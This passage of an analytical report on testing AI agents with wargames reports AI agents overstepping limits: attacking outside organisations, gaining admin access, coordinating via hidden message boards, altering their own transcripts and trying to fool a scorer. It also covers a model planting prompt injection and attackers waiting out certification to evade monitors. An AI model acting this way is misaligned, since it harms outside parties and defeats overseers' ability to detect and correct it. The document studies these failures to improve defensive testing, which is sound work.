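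The problem was worse in a simulation in which ten language models managed shared resources for 30 rounds. In each round, the group chose how to invest using unreliable forecasts from a simulated prediction market. The researchers told some models to make the group as rich as possible and others to ruin it while appearing reasonable. They varied the share of saboteurs from none to 90% and compared three ways of making decisions: a vote by everyone, elected representatives, and a system in which members could delegate their votes according to performance.

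The saboteurs drifted toward cooperation despite their instructions, and the group's decision-making broke down only when they made up a very large share of it. Six saboteurs out of ten could win every direct vote if they stayed in role, so when a group with a saboteur majority still does well, the most likely explanation is that the saboteurs aren't very hostile. The researchers blamed the result on their difficulty in keeping the models in role, and did not present it as proof that the voting systems were robust.

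The simulation can't show why the models drifted. Their training to be helpful may have outweighed the original instruction, or that instruction may have lost influence as the record of the game grew longer. The models were also ordered to seem reasonable, so they may have started cooperating as a pretense and never stopped. AI players in Payne's nuclear games erred in the other direction and escalated nearly every time, so testers can't predict what their Red will do from a general rule about how language models behave.

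Testers can check whether Red is trying by playing a few games with the defences switched off, in which any serious attacker should succeed. In the accounts department, an AI Red that steals nothing when every payment goes through unchecked isn't fit to test the checks. Testers could also have a simple program play Red, always picking the most harmful action available. If the program does more damage than the language model, the model is either incompetent or holding back.

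These checks have to continue throughout a long game, because a Red that attacks on the first day may have stopped by the tenth. If Red writes down its plan each turn, as wargamers ask human players to do, a reader can see when the plans start to serve Blue. A clever attacker may wait for weeks before acting, so quiet turns aren't always a sign of drift. But a waiting attacker should be able to name what it is waiting for, and control can check later whether it acted when that happened.

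Xu and colleagues' design makes drift easier to spot, since the attacker has a single concrete goal and a judge checks after each attempt whether it has achieved it. But the design also makes the game narrower. A saboteur in the investment simulation could pursue its goal in many ways over 30 rounds, which made its behaviour more interesting and harder to check.

### Exercises closest to wargames

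Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute held a small game in which a Red team and a Blue team fought over an AI system. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes the system as a swarm of surveillance drones that guards the edge of a military base. An AI agent turns one operator's wishes into commands for the drones, and an image recognition model looks for intruders.

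Blue prepared with STPA-Sec, a security analysis method that works backwards from harm. Analysts list the losses they must prevent, such as deaths or mission failure. They then identify the dangerous conditions that could lead to those losses, the commands that could create those conditions if given or omitted, and the attacks that could cause those errors. For example, a missing alert about an intruder could lead to the loss of the base, so Blue has to work out what could suppress the alert.

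Red used a version of the same method with much less information. It had to work out what any such system must do, such as plan a route and avoid obstacles, and then look for attacks that would work however Blue had built its system. All five functions that Red inferred existed in Blue's design. Red also identified a danger that Blue had missed, that a drone might become uncontrollable. The teams named the same four kinds of loss, but Blue ranked deaths and injuries first, while Red was most interested in sensitive information.

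Red proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. Blue had failed to anticipate 11 of them, and 10 were at least partly successful. One attack, disguising intruders as friendly troops, failed because Blue had planned to give its own people machine-readable tags. Blue had no answer to another, which would have created ambiguous signs of activity to lure a drone away from the real intruders.

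The teams couldn't settle every attack by discussion. They decided that one, which used printed patterns to confuse the image recognition, would have to be tested in practice. The designers learned from the game which attacks were worth testing this way, and that seems the right use of a game on paper. Its successes and failures are mostly judgements about a design, so 10 out of 21 isn't an attack success rate.

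Walsh and colleagues think the method led Red to target the whole system, whereas other red teams often concentrate on the model. Many of the proposed attacks support this, including ones that would drain a drone's battery or flood the operator with alerts. But no other Red team attacked the same system without the method, so the exercise can't show how much the method contributed. The exercise also had only one exchange of moves, in which Blue chose its protections and Red tried to get around them. Another round would have shown whether Blue could deal with the lure without exposing another part of the perimeter.

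NATO's Crossed Swords is much larger and has people on both sides, but AI agents have a different role in it. The exercise trains military headquarters and technical specialists in attacking and defending computer networks. It ran from 27 October to 7 November 2025 (Hoover, 2026, *Maryland Guard Participates in Crossed Swords 25 with Estonian Partners*). *Exercise Crossed Swords*, by Dall and Hladky, two of the exercise's directors, describes about 240 participants, two cyber headquarters, units that carried out attacks, and teams that hunted for intruders and investigated break-ins. Legal advisers and special operations forces also took part.

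The organisers also tried language models as planning assistants. The participants first planned without AI, then with openly available models running on a modest server. Dall and Hladky report that the models produced in seconds what would have taken people hours to compile, although it took expertise to ask the right questions and catch the errors. Because everyone planned without AI first, some of the improvement may have come from practice. The organisers could have checked this by having half the participants use AI first.

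AI played a larger part in the 2026 exercise than in the previous year's. The exercise ran in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November with more than 250 participants from over 40 countries, according to *AI Enters NATO’s Cyber Drill* (Teige, 2026). *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the organisers used AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak in the training for offensive operations. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that NATO operators built and deployed agents with OpenAI's help in an exercise that month.

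If defenders use prompt injection against an attacker's agent that is exploring their network, the agent may start working for them. An exercise like Crossed Swords would be a good place to test this because it already has human opponents who can react. Organisers would need to score these injection attacks separately, since a unit could win the exercise even while its agents were leaking its plans.

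The US Army has used a lighter format, the tabletop exercise. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) describes one held in April 2026, in which senior people from 14 companies and several military commands worked through an imagined crisis in the Indo-Pacific. They considered how AI agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a research organisation in Washington, designed and ran the exercise. A session like this can reveal who would have to approve an agent's actions during a crisis, but it can't measure how an agent behaves under attack.

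### Which wargame features each design has

The table compares what attackers and defenders could do in each design. "Damage lasts" means the effects of one attack remain in place for the next.

| Design | Attacker learns from failure | Attacker coordinates | Damage lasts | Defender responds | AI is the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues' contest | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Nasr and colleagues' attacks | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
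| Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Shapira and colleagues | Yes | Not organised | Yes | Informally | Yes |
| Balassone and colleagues | Within 15 minutes | No | Within a match | Yes | No |
| Shared-resources simulation | Unreliably | Unreliably | Yes, for 30 rounds | Through votes | Yes |
| Walsh and colleagues | No | No | No | Only in advance | Yes |
| Crossed Swords | Yes | Yes | During the exercise | Yes | Not its purpose |

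The designs also differ in what the attacker can see and how outcomes are judged. Walsh and colleagues kept Blue's design from Red, as in a closed wargame, while Xu and colleagues let the attacker read every message. Hack The Box automatically scored file captures and service interruptions, but the drone game needed people to decide whether an attack would work. Shapira and colleagues had no referee and relied on participants to document what happened.

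None of the designs that target AI agents has an organised Blue team that watches for attacks, responds over several turns and loses points for stopping honest work. Testers could build most of this by combining two of the designs. They could keep the live agents and lasting damage of Shapira and colleagues' exercise, give the agents' owners a shared goal, and award them points for every service they keep running, as Hack The Box does.

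## Attacks by AI agents observed in 2025 and 2026

Testers can learn from real incidents what contests and exercises leave out, because real attackers don't follow an organiser's rules. The best-documented cases date from July 2026, when AI agents taking security tests attacked outside organisations without being told to. In an earlier case, people directed the agents.

### An espionage campaign with people in charge

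In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and used Anthropic's Claude to try to break into them, succeeding in a small number of cases. They divided the work into harmless-looking pieces and told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decision points.

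This was in effect a mixed cell of people and AI agents, like the one Panda and Reddie's advice points to. Claude also overstated its results and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Testers should likewise score what an AI Red achieves rather than what it reports. Anthropic's account is limited, because the company could see only what the operators did through its service, and it published few details that outsiders could check.

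### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some for days, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they all installed software from one internal server. They found ways to use that server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet.

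OpenAI published a technical report on what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' part in it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another on the server and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
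| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | Responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, started a new message board and found exposed Hugging Face credentials | No reported response |
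| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and took private data and code | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16–21 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI detected its agents' activity on 19 July |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Responders already knew that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. OpenAI doesn't explain why the on-call staff let the run continue. Perhaps the activity seemed less alarming because they knew it came from a test. After the outage, the incident-response leaders still didn't recognise the importance of the message board, although other employees had seen it.

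A test with an alert supervisor who sees everything would miss this kind of failure. An accounts clerk might notice an odd payment while a technician restarts an overloaded server, without either knowing what the other has seen. Testers should give such clues to different people, supply innocent explanations for some of the clues, and measure how long it takes before someone with the authority to stop the agents understands what is happening.

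The rebuild also didn't fully reset the system. It erased the old messages and closed the route the agents had used, but agents reached the internet again early on 8 July, about three hours after the first runs in METR's records began. OpenAI notes that the research model behind most of the activity had been in training while the earlier message board existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. But the agent that started the new board didn't know of an earlier one, and its recorded reasoning shows that it worked out the idea itself. Training may have made it more likely to think of the idea, but nobody has tested this.

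Then, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model continued the campaign, using material that earlier agents had left in storage to regain administrator access. Testers can reproduce this by handing a damaged system to a new Red, but they should use a fixed version of each model throughout the campaign. A model that keeps training may carry lessons from one game to the next even if testers delete its notes.

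The alert on 19 July, which concerned the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, came nearly eight days after the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI connected the incident to its own agents on 20 July.

OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but OpenAI improved its ability to spot such behaviour after studying the incident. The result is therefore evidence that the monitor can catch an attack its developers already know about, but much weaker evidence that it would catch a new one.

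### How the agents divided the work

About 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The attackers were a small minority of the agents OpenAI had launched, but they included over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. An agent's behaviour depended heavily on whether it had found the others, so an average over all the agents would make the danger look slight.

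The board began with one agent asking for help with a task it had found to be impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget, and the first agent handed over its notes. The second agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it issued about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with the coordinator.

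The coordinator didn't command the whole group. Its share of the assignments fell to about 5% by 11 July, and other agents led the attack on Hugging Face, sorting participants into separate lines of work. Early on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and activity dropped sharply. METR couldn't find out why they stopped. The drop doesn't show how much the attack depended on its leaders, because many ordinary participants stopped too and the agents had found little of use to them at Hugging Face.

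Some agents recruited others that had little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but give the group useful information. In one experiment, agents arranged for information about the scoring process to reach the board after they had submitted their answers and shut down. A benchmark that scores each agent separately would record these agents as failures, so testers who face a Red made up of many agents need to score what the group achieves.

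The agents also developed rules that let them ask others to hold off, claim ownership of a piece of shared work, or veto a plan. The rules worked unevenly. One agent, for example, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and then went ahead. At first, anyone who could write to the board could use any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

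An outside attacker with access to the board could therefore probably have redirected some of the agents by posting false assignments. Nobody tried this, but it would be an easy attack to include in a game. Red could send an agent in the accounts department an instruction that appears to come from the department's coordinating agent. Testers could then record how many agents act on the instruction, how many pass it on and whether any check it.

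Many of the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The agents did show restraint, but inconsistently. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, although both were working with a group that was using stolen access. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which an agent alerted anyone. Some noted that they had no way to contact a person. A realistic test should give agents a channel for reporting suspicious behaviour and record whether they use it, because an honest agent that stays silent doesn't help Blue.

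### Did coordination make them stronger?

METR believes the group reached milestones that even a long-running single agent probably would not have reached, though it acknowledges that it ran no experiment to check this. The agents never achieved their main goal of finding a general way to cheat the benchmark, and some of their coordination may have been wasted effort.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) argues that agents work well when they treat one another as tools, with clear requests and answers, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals. The study also includes a controlled comparison. According to a Chinese summary by 冷眸, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (2026), 45 agents with a shared forum looked for flaws in 15 software projects and found 266, using about 27 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). Agents working independently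 found 21, using about 6.5 million tokens.

The group used roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw and the independent agents used 310,000, but this comparison overstates the group's advantage. About half of the group's discoveries were in parts of the software that the independent agents hadn't been told to search. Within the parts that both searched, they used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Both found only 12 of the same flaws, so coordination mainly changed where the agents looked.

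The Hugging Face attack fits this pattern. After one agent found a way to extract files and another reproduced it, hundreds abandoned other projects and joined in within hours. Blue may achieve little by closing off one unpromising route when a single discovery elsewhere can redirect the entire attack. A Red made up of independent agents, each with an assigned target, would not put Blue under this kind of pressure.

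### Effort spent on a check that did not exist

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

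Instead, METR estimates that most activity on the board between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack went into deceiving this imaginary scorer. Agents tried to interfere with the scoring, alter the records of their own actions and replace the software they were supposed to break into. They turned to Hugging Face partly because they hoped that data stored there would reveal how the scoring worked.

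OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60, and solutions or records for about 30. METR's researchers didn't check these classifications carefully. Since most agents had both motives, the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis.

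Impossible tasks are important in both accounts. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Impossibility may not explain all of that difference. Agents that can't finish a task keep working, so some may have joined the board simply because they had longer to find it. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join.

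The episode shows that Red's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the defence, even false ones. In an agent test, control should ask Red each turn which checks it expects to face. If Red avoids the telephone because it wrongly thinks the company records every call, the absence of telephone fraud is weak evidence that the callback rule works.

It also shows that an AI Red may attack the test instead of the target. Control should therefore keep the scoring and the official logs on systems that neither side can reach, and treat any attempt to reach them as a reason to pause the game. Control should also confirm that every task is possible, or tell the agents that some are impossible and let them report those without penalty.

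### The investigation as an after-action review

METR tried to reconstruct who did what, when and why, much as participants in an after-action review do. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they couldn't read most of the material themselves.

The investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators caught some serious mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one summarised an attempt to slip malicious code into a private project under an innocent label, it did not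 make clear that the act was deceptive.

GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found no sign that the model lied in its analysis but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie. Testers can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer to analyse a game, and by having people read a random sample of transcripts in full rather than only the passages the analyst selects.

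The records had gaps. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board for the week it studied. Some conversations took place elsewhere, and many transcripts were missing short stretches. In about 7% of transcripts, an agent had altered what the record showed. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful changes would have been harder to find. To check its coverage, METR drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them, a method testers could easily use.

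For METR's first visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. These transcripts could show how the attack worked, but not how many of the agents on the board stayed out of it. METR did not receive a set meant to include everyone who used the board until its third visit, and it then revised its report substantially.

OpenAI set the dates, agreed on seven questions with the investigators, and could remove confidential information. Six of the questions closely followed ones METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where its report notes otherwise. It took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that it made some editorial choices with the aim of not discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. This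 admission is helpful, but it also shows why investigators should have a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

The review covered Red far better than Blue. The agents had recorded their reasoning as they went, like players filling in move sheets, but METR's remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the explanation of the June decision, the outage and the restart. The two accounts differ even on simple facts. METR describes an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. In a proper debrief, reviewers would have settled such differences and asked the on-call staff what they believed on 27 June, before hindsight changed their memories.

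### Replaying an attack with different information

METR couldn't rerun the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute were able to investigate an incident of their own in more depth.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, during tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 attempts at two security challenges. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs of its model Mythos 5.

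In the worst case, Mythos 5 sent malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. It also planted a prompt injection for any AI assistants that might review the code. The attempt failed and, as far as the institute knows, harmed nobody. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in a separate run, an agent left access to its account where others taking the same test could find it, and later added instructions for working together. OpenAI's agents were therefore not the only ones to improvise cooperation.

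During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as characters in the exercise. If it attacked only because of this mistake, better information should have stopped it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) explains why AISI investigated this separately from the security failures, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

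They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, simulating the responses to its actions so that nobody could be hurt. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm real people and whether it was allowed.

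After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but it still attacked in every observed run, even with all 16. With a further section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. Such an order would normally appear in the system's main instructions, where it might have more effect.

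Six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depends partly on the question, since the researchers found clear evidence of it in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that its conduct was being tested. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

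By replaying the same moment and changing only what the model had been told, the researchers showed that missing information was not enough to explain the attack. The transcript of the original incident could not have shown this. Wargamers can rarely replay a moment this way when they dispute a ruling. The gap between the models' answers and their actions is also similar to the one Reddie and Goldblum found between their survey and their game.

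The replays were still simulations, so a model that called its target simulated was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues nonetheless recommend counting bad behaviour as evidence even when a model says it is in a test, because Mythos 5 had said much the same while dealing with real people. Ignoring that advice when testing agents that handle real money would be reckless, but treating every simulated attack as a forecast of a real one would also mislead.

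### What incidents leave out

Investigators can miss incidents when their searches leave out relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company found only in August. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The wider search still covered only one company's records, and it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged.

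Detected incidents are also probably noisier than undetected ones. OpenAI's agents set off alarms by scanning the network and overloading a server, and the UK institute noticed its agents because of unusual data transfers. If defenders caught 90 of 100 noisy attackers and 10 of 100 quiet ones, investigators might conclude that 90% of attackers are noisy, when only half are. METR found that the agents at OpenAI rarely tried to hide from people, so a Red modelled on them would be much easier to notice than a competent spy.

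Nobody has counted how many similar tests ended without a break-in, so the July cases can't show how likely one was. Several possible causes were also present at once: a model trained to persist and collaborate, impossible tasks, a shared server, long runs and missing safeguards. To find out how much each contributed, someone would have to compare groups of agents that differed in only one of these causes.

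OpenAI has made one such comparison, in preliminary experiments. The instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. If that result holds up, the behaviour seen in July is a poor guide to how often the same models would break into outside systems in ordinary use. However, OpenAI sells the models and wrote the test after the incident, and the test had no human attacker urging the agents on.

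## What a limited test can prove about an attacker who adapts

A failure rate can't be calculated from incidents, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. A company can count its own tests, but a clean record doesn't rule out a substantial failure rate. If Red mounts 30 separate campaigns against the accounts department and never gets a false invoice paid, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%.

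If every campaign has the same chance p of success and the campaigns are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10% and n = 30, that is about 4%. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which all n campaigns would have only a 5% chance of failing. For 30 campaigns, it is 9.5%, and dividing three by the number of campaigns gives nearly the same answer. Red would therefore have to fail about 300 times in a row before the company could put the rate below 1%, and about 3,000 times to put it below 0.1%. Games with human supervisors will rarely include more than a few dozen campaigns. The bound also assumes that the testers notice every success, so it is too low if an AI judge misses some.

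### Many attacks, few campaigns

The same rule applies to campaigns rather than individual attacks, because the attacks within a campaign aren't independent. They share a Red cell, a plan and a starting state, and each builds on what the last one revealed. If Red runs 36 campaigns of 50 attacks each and all 1,800 attacks fail, applying the rule to attacks would give an upper bound of 0.17% per attack, but only by treating every failure as separate evidence. If Red spends a whole campaign trying to beat a filter it can't beat, its 50 failures are close to one failure repeated. Successes can also be linked. For example, many of the last 47 attacks in a campaign may succeed if Red discovers on the third that clerks don't call suppliers back.

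Statisticians measure this likeness with a correlation, which is 0 if attacks in the same campaign are no more alike than attacks in different ones, and 1 if all the attacks in a campaign have the same result. The correlation shrinks the effective sample by a factor called the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1) × r for campaigns of m attacks with a correlation of r. With 50 attacks per campaign and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8, so the 1,800 attacks carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. The upper bound rises to about 1.8%, roughly ten times what it would be if all the attacks were independent. Kohli's formula for the effective number of AI judges makes the same correction.

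Doubling the length of every campaign would barely help, because 3,600 attacks in 36 campaigns give only as much statistical precision as 173 independent attacks. Splitting the original 1,800 attacks into 72 campaigns of 25 would make them equivalent to 310. But short campaigns leave no time for slow attacks, so testers have to give up some precision to study a patient attacker.

The 0.2 is only an example. Testers can estimate the correlation from how much the campaigns' results differ. If each attack has an independent 10% chance of success, a campaign of 50 will usually have between three and seven successes. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation rises from about two successes to seven, so many campaigns will have none and a few will have more than fifteen. If every attack fails, the results don't differ, and testers can't estimate the correlation this way. It is then safest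 to count each campaign once. With 36 clean campaigns, this gives an upper bound of 8% on the chance that a campaign has at least one success. The company probably cares more about that chance than about the success rate per attack, since one success in 50 attempts may be all a thief needs. But the campaigns themselves may not be independent if the same AI model plays Red with the same briefing in all of them.

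### An attacker who waits for approval

A larger sample helps only if the system behaves the same way after the test as during it. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) calculated how much harm an attacker can do by waiting to attack until an evaluator certifies the system. Some carmakers did something similar with software that cut emissions only during official tests.

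In Singh's model, the evaluator watches the system do one task after another and records whether each ends in a harmful event. When the record is good enough, the evaluator certifies the system. The attacker controls something the system reads, such as the replies from a banking tool, so the AI model itself need not be deceptive. The result depends on four assumptions:

- The attacker learns about the certificate before its next move.
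- The evaluator can't withdraw the certificate and doesn't inspect later tasks.
- While the attacker waits, everything the evaluator can see follows the same probabilities as in a system that nobody is attacking. Matching the average failure rate isn't enough.
- The attacker keeps its access after certification, and can then raise the chance of a harmful event in each task from p to v.

The evaluator must also certify an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is the highest acceptable chance of failing to certify it. Otherwise, the evaluator could avoid wrong certifications by never certifying anything.

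Because the waiting attacker leaves no trace, the evaluator certifies the attacked system as often as an unattacked one. Each task after that carries an extra v − p chance of harm. Over H tasks, the expected number of extra harmful events is therefore at least

H × (v − p) × (1 − γ).

Suppose the system does 40 tasks after certification, the attacker can raise the chance of harm per task by 67.5 percentage points, from 22.5% to 90%, and the evaluator certifies at least 95% of unattacked systems. The attack then adds about 26 harmful events (40 × 0.675 × 0.95 = 25.65). Without it, there would have been about nine.

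The length of the assessment doesn't appear in the formula. A stricter test can support a stronger claim about how the system behaved while the evaluator was watching, but it can require far more tasks. Singh calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 45% from one of 46% would take at least 22,900 tasks on average, with a 5% chance of failing to certify the better system and less than a 1% chance of certifying the worse one. An evaluator who ran all those tasks would still face the same 26 events if the attacker waited.

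The certificate accurately reports that the system behaved well during the assessment, but it is a mistake to treat it as a guarantee of how the system will behave later.

### Testing the waiting strategy

Singh tried the strategy in a simulation where language models directed robots. An episode counted as a violation if the models ordered two robots closer together than a set distance. The attacking program could hide collision warnings but left them alone until the evaluator certified the system. Of the 36 usable episodes after certification, 34 were violations, compared with about eight expected from the rate Singh had measured without an attack.

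In the most dramatic case, the evaluator certified the system after only three clean episodes because its test only had to rule out a violation rate of 88%. Singh describes that figure as a diagnostic setting rather than a safety threshold. In a second robot scenario, a similar program caused violations in 14 of 31 later episodes (45%). Singh had measured the same rate without an attack during calibration, although a later set of unattacked episodes had a rate of only 23%.

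A better-controlled experiment used banking tasks from AgentDojo. Singh ran 48 assessments without an attack, and all of them ended in certification. Singh then continued each one in two copies with the same four tasks. In one copy, chosen at random, the attacker planted instructions to transfer money or change the user's password. The planted instructions worked in 96 of 192 tasks. In the other copies, 191 tasks had no violations and one timed out. Even if the timeout counts as a violation, the attack caused 1.98 extra violations per four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). The banking agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, so the 50% success rate is weak evidence about current agents.

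A company might try to defeat the waiting attacker by keeping the certification date secret. Singh tested this with an AI attacker that received a note before each task. The note read "review" 80% of the time before certification and 20% afterwards. On average, the attacker put the chance that certification had happened at 7% beforehand and 74% afterwards. Secrecy roughly halved the violations in the eight tasks after certification, to 2.07 from the about four that an attacker who knew the date would have caused.

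The notes may not have helped much. An attacker whose notes were coin flips caused 1.41 violations, and a simple program that always started at task 18 caused 1.77. The advantage of real notes over coin flips could disappear if all the missing results were unfavorable.

### Watching after approval

Singh's remedy is a monitor that keeps running after certification. After each task, it compares how well the record fits the permitted violation rate, here 5%, with how well it fits a range of higher rates. If the higher rates fit 20 times better on average, it shuts the system down permanently. A system that stays within the permitted rate has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever triggering a shutdown.

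In 48 sets of 24 banking tasks, an AI attacker caused an average of 12.00 violations without the monitor and 3.81 with it, even though the attacker knew the rule and could see the current score. But the monitor also cut the average number of tasks the system carried out from 24.00 to 12.21, and this lost work is a drawback, as it was in the port game. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. So nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from the system doing less work, and the rest came from the attacker holding back to avoid detection.

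The monitor raised no alarm in 48 sets that contained no attack. By the same calculation as for failed campaigns, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 6%.

The monitor has other limits. It needs accurate records of what happened. It can react only after some harm has occurred, so it can't prevent the loss if the first false payment empties the account. An attacker who causes violations in just under 5% of tasks will probably never trigger it. Singh has not released the code or the episode records, so outsiders can check the proof but not the experimental results.

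### Inspectors and violators

Game theorists studied the same problem long before anyone tested AI agents. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources tries to catch someone who has a duty to obey a rule and a reason to break it. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962), a RAND study, considers an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from a factory or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Dresher noted that the other side may tamper with what the inspector samples from. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) extends ordinary statistical testing to include an opponent who can choose how to behave in light of the test.

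Suppose a company can audit its payments on Monday or Tuesday but not both, and a dishonest clerk can see whether the audit has happened. The clerk gains one point for a false payment that succeeds, loses one for a payment the auditor catches, and gets nothing for behaving honestly. If the auditor always comes on Monday, the clerk steals on Tuesday. If the auditor picks the day by tossing a fair coin, stealing on Monday gains nothing on average. Waiting gains half a point on average, because half the time the audit is over by Tuesday and the clerk can steal safely, and the rest of the time the clerk can stay honest and lose nothing.

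The auditor does best by coming on Monday with a probability of one-third. Stealing on Monday then succeeds two times in three and fails once, for an average gain of a third of a point. Waiting gives a safe theft one time in three, for the same average gain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of this game, with any number of days and inspections. In von Stengel's version, the inspector's best schedule doesn't depend on how many thefts have already succeeded, which is useful because the inspector usually can't know.

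If the inspector can publicly commit to a random schedule, the violator obeys the rule while any inspections remain and breaks it once they run out. Certification in Singh's model has much the same effect as the last inspection. A company can avoid this by giving every day the same chance of an audit and never announcing a last one. If a theft would gain £9,000 and discovery would cost the attacker access worth £81,000, any daily chance above 10% means the theft loses the attacker money on average, because at 10% the expected gain (0.9 × £9,000) equals the expected loss (0.1 × £81,000).

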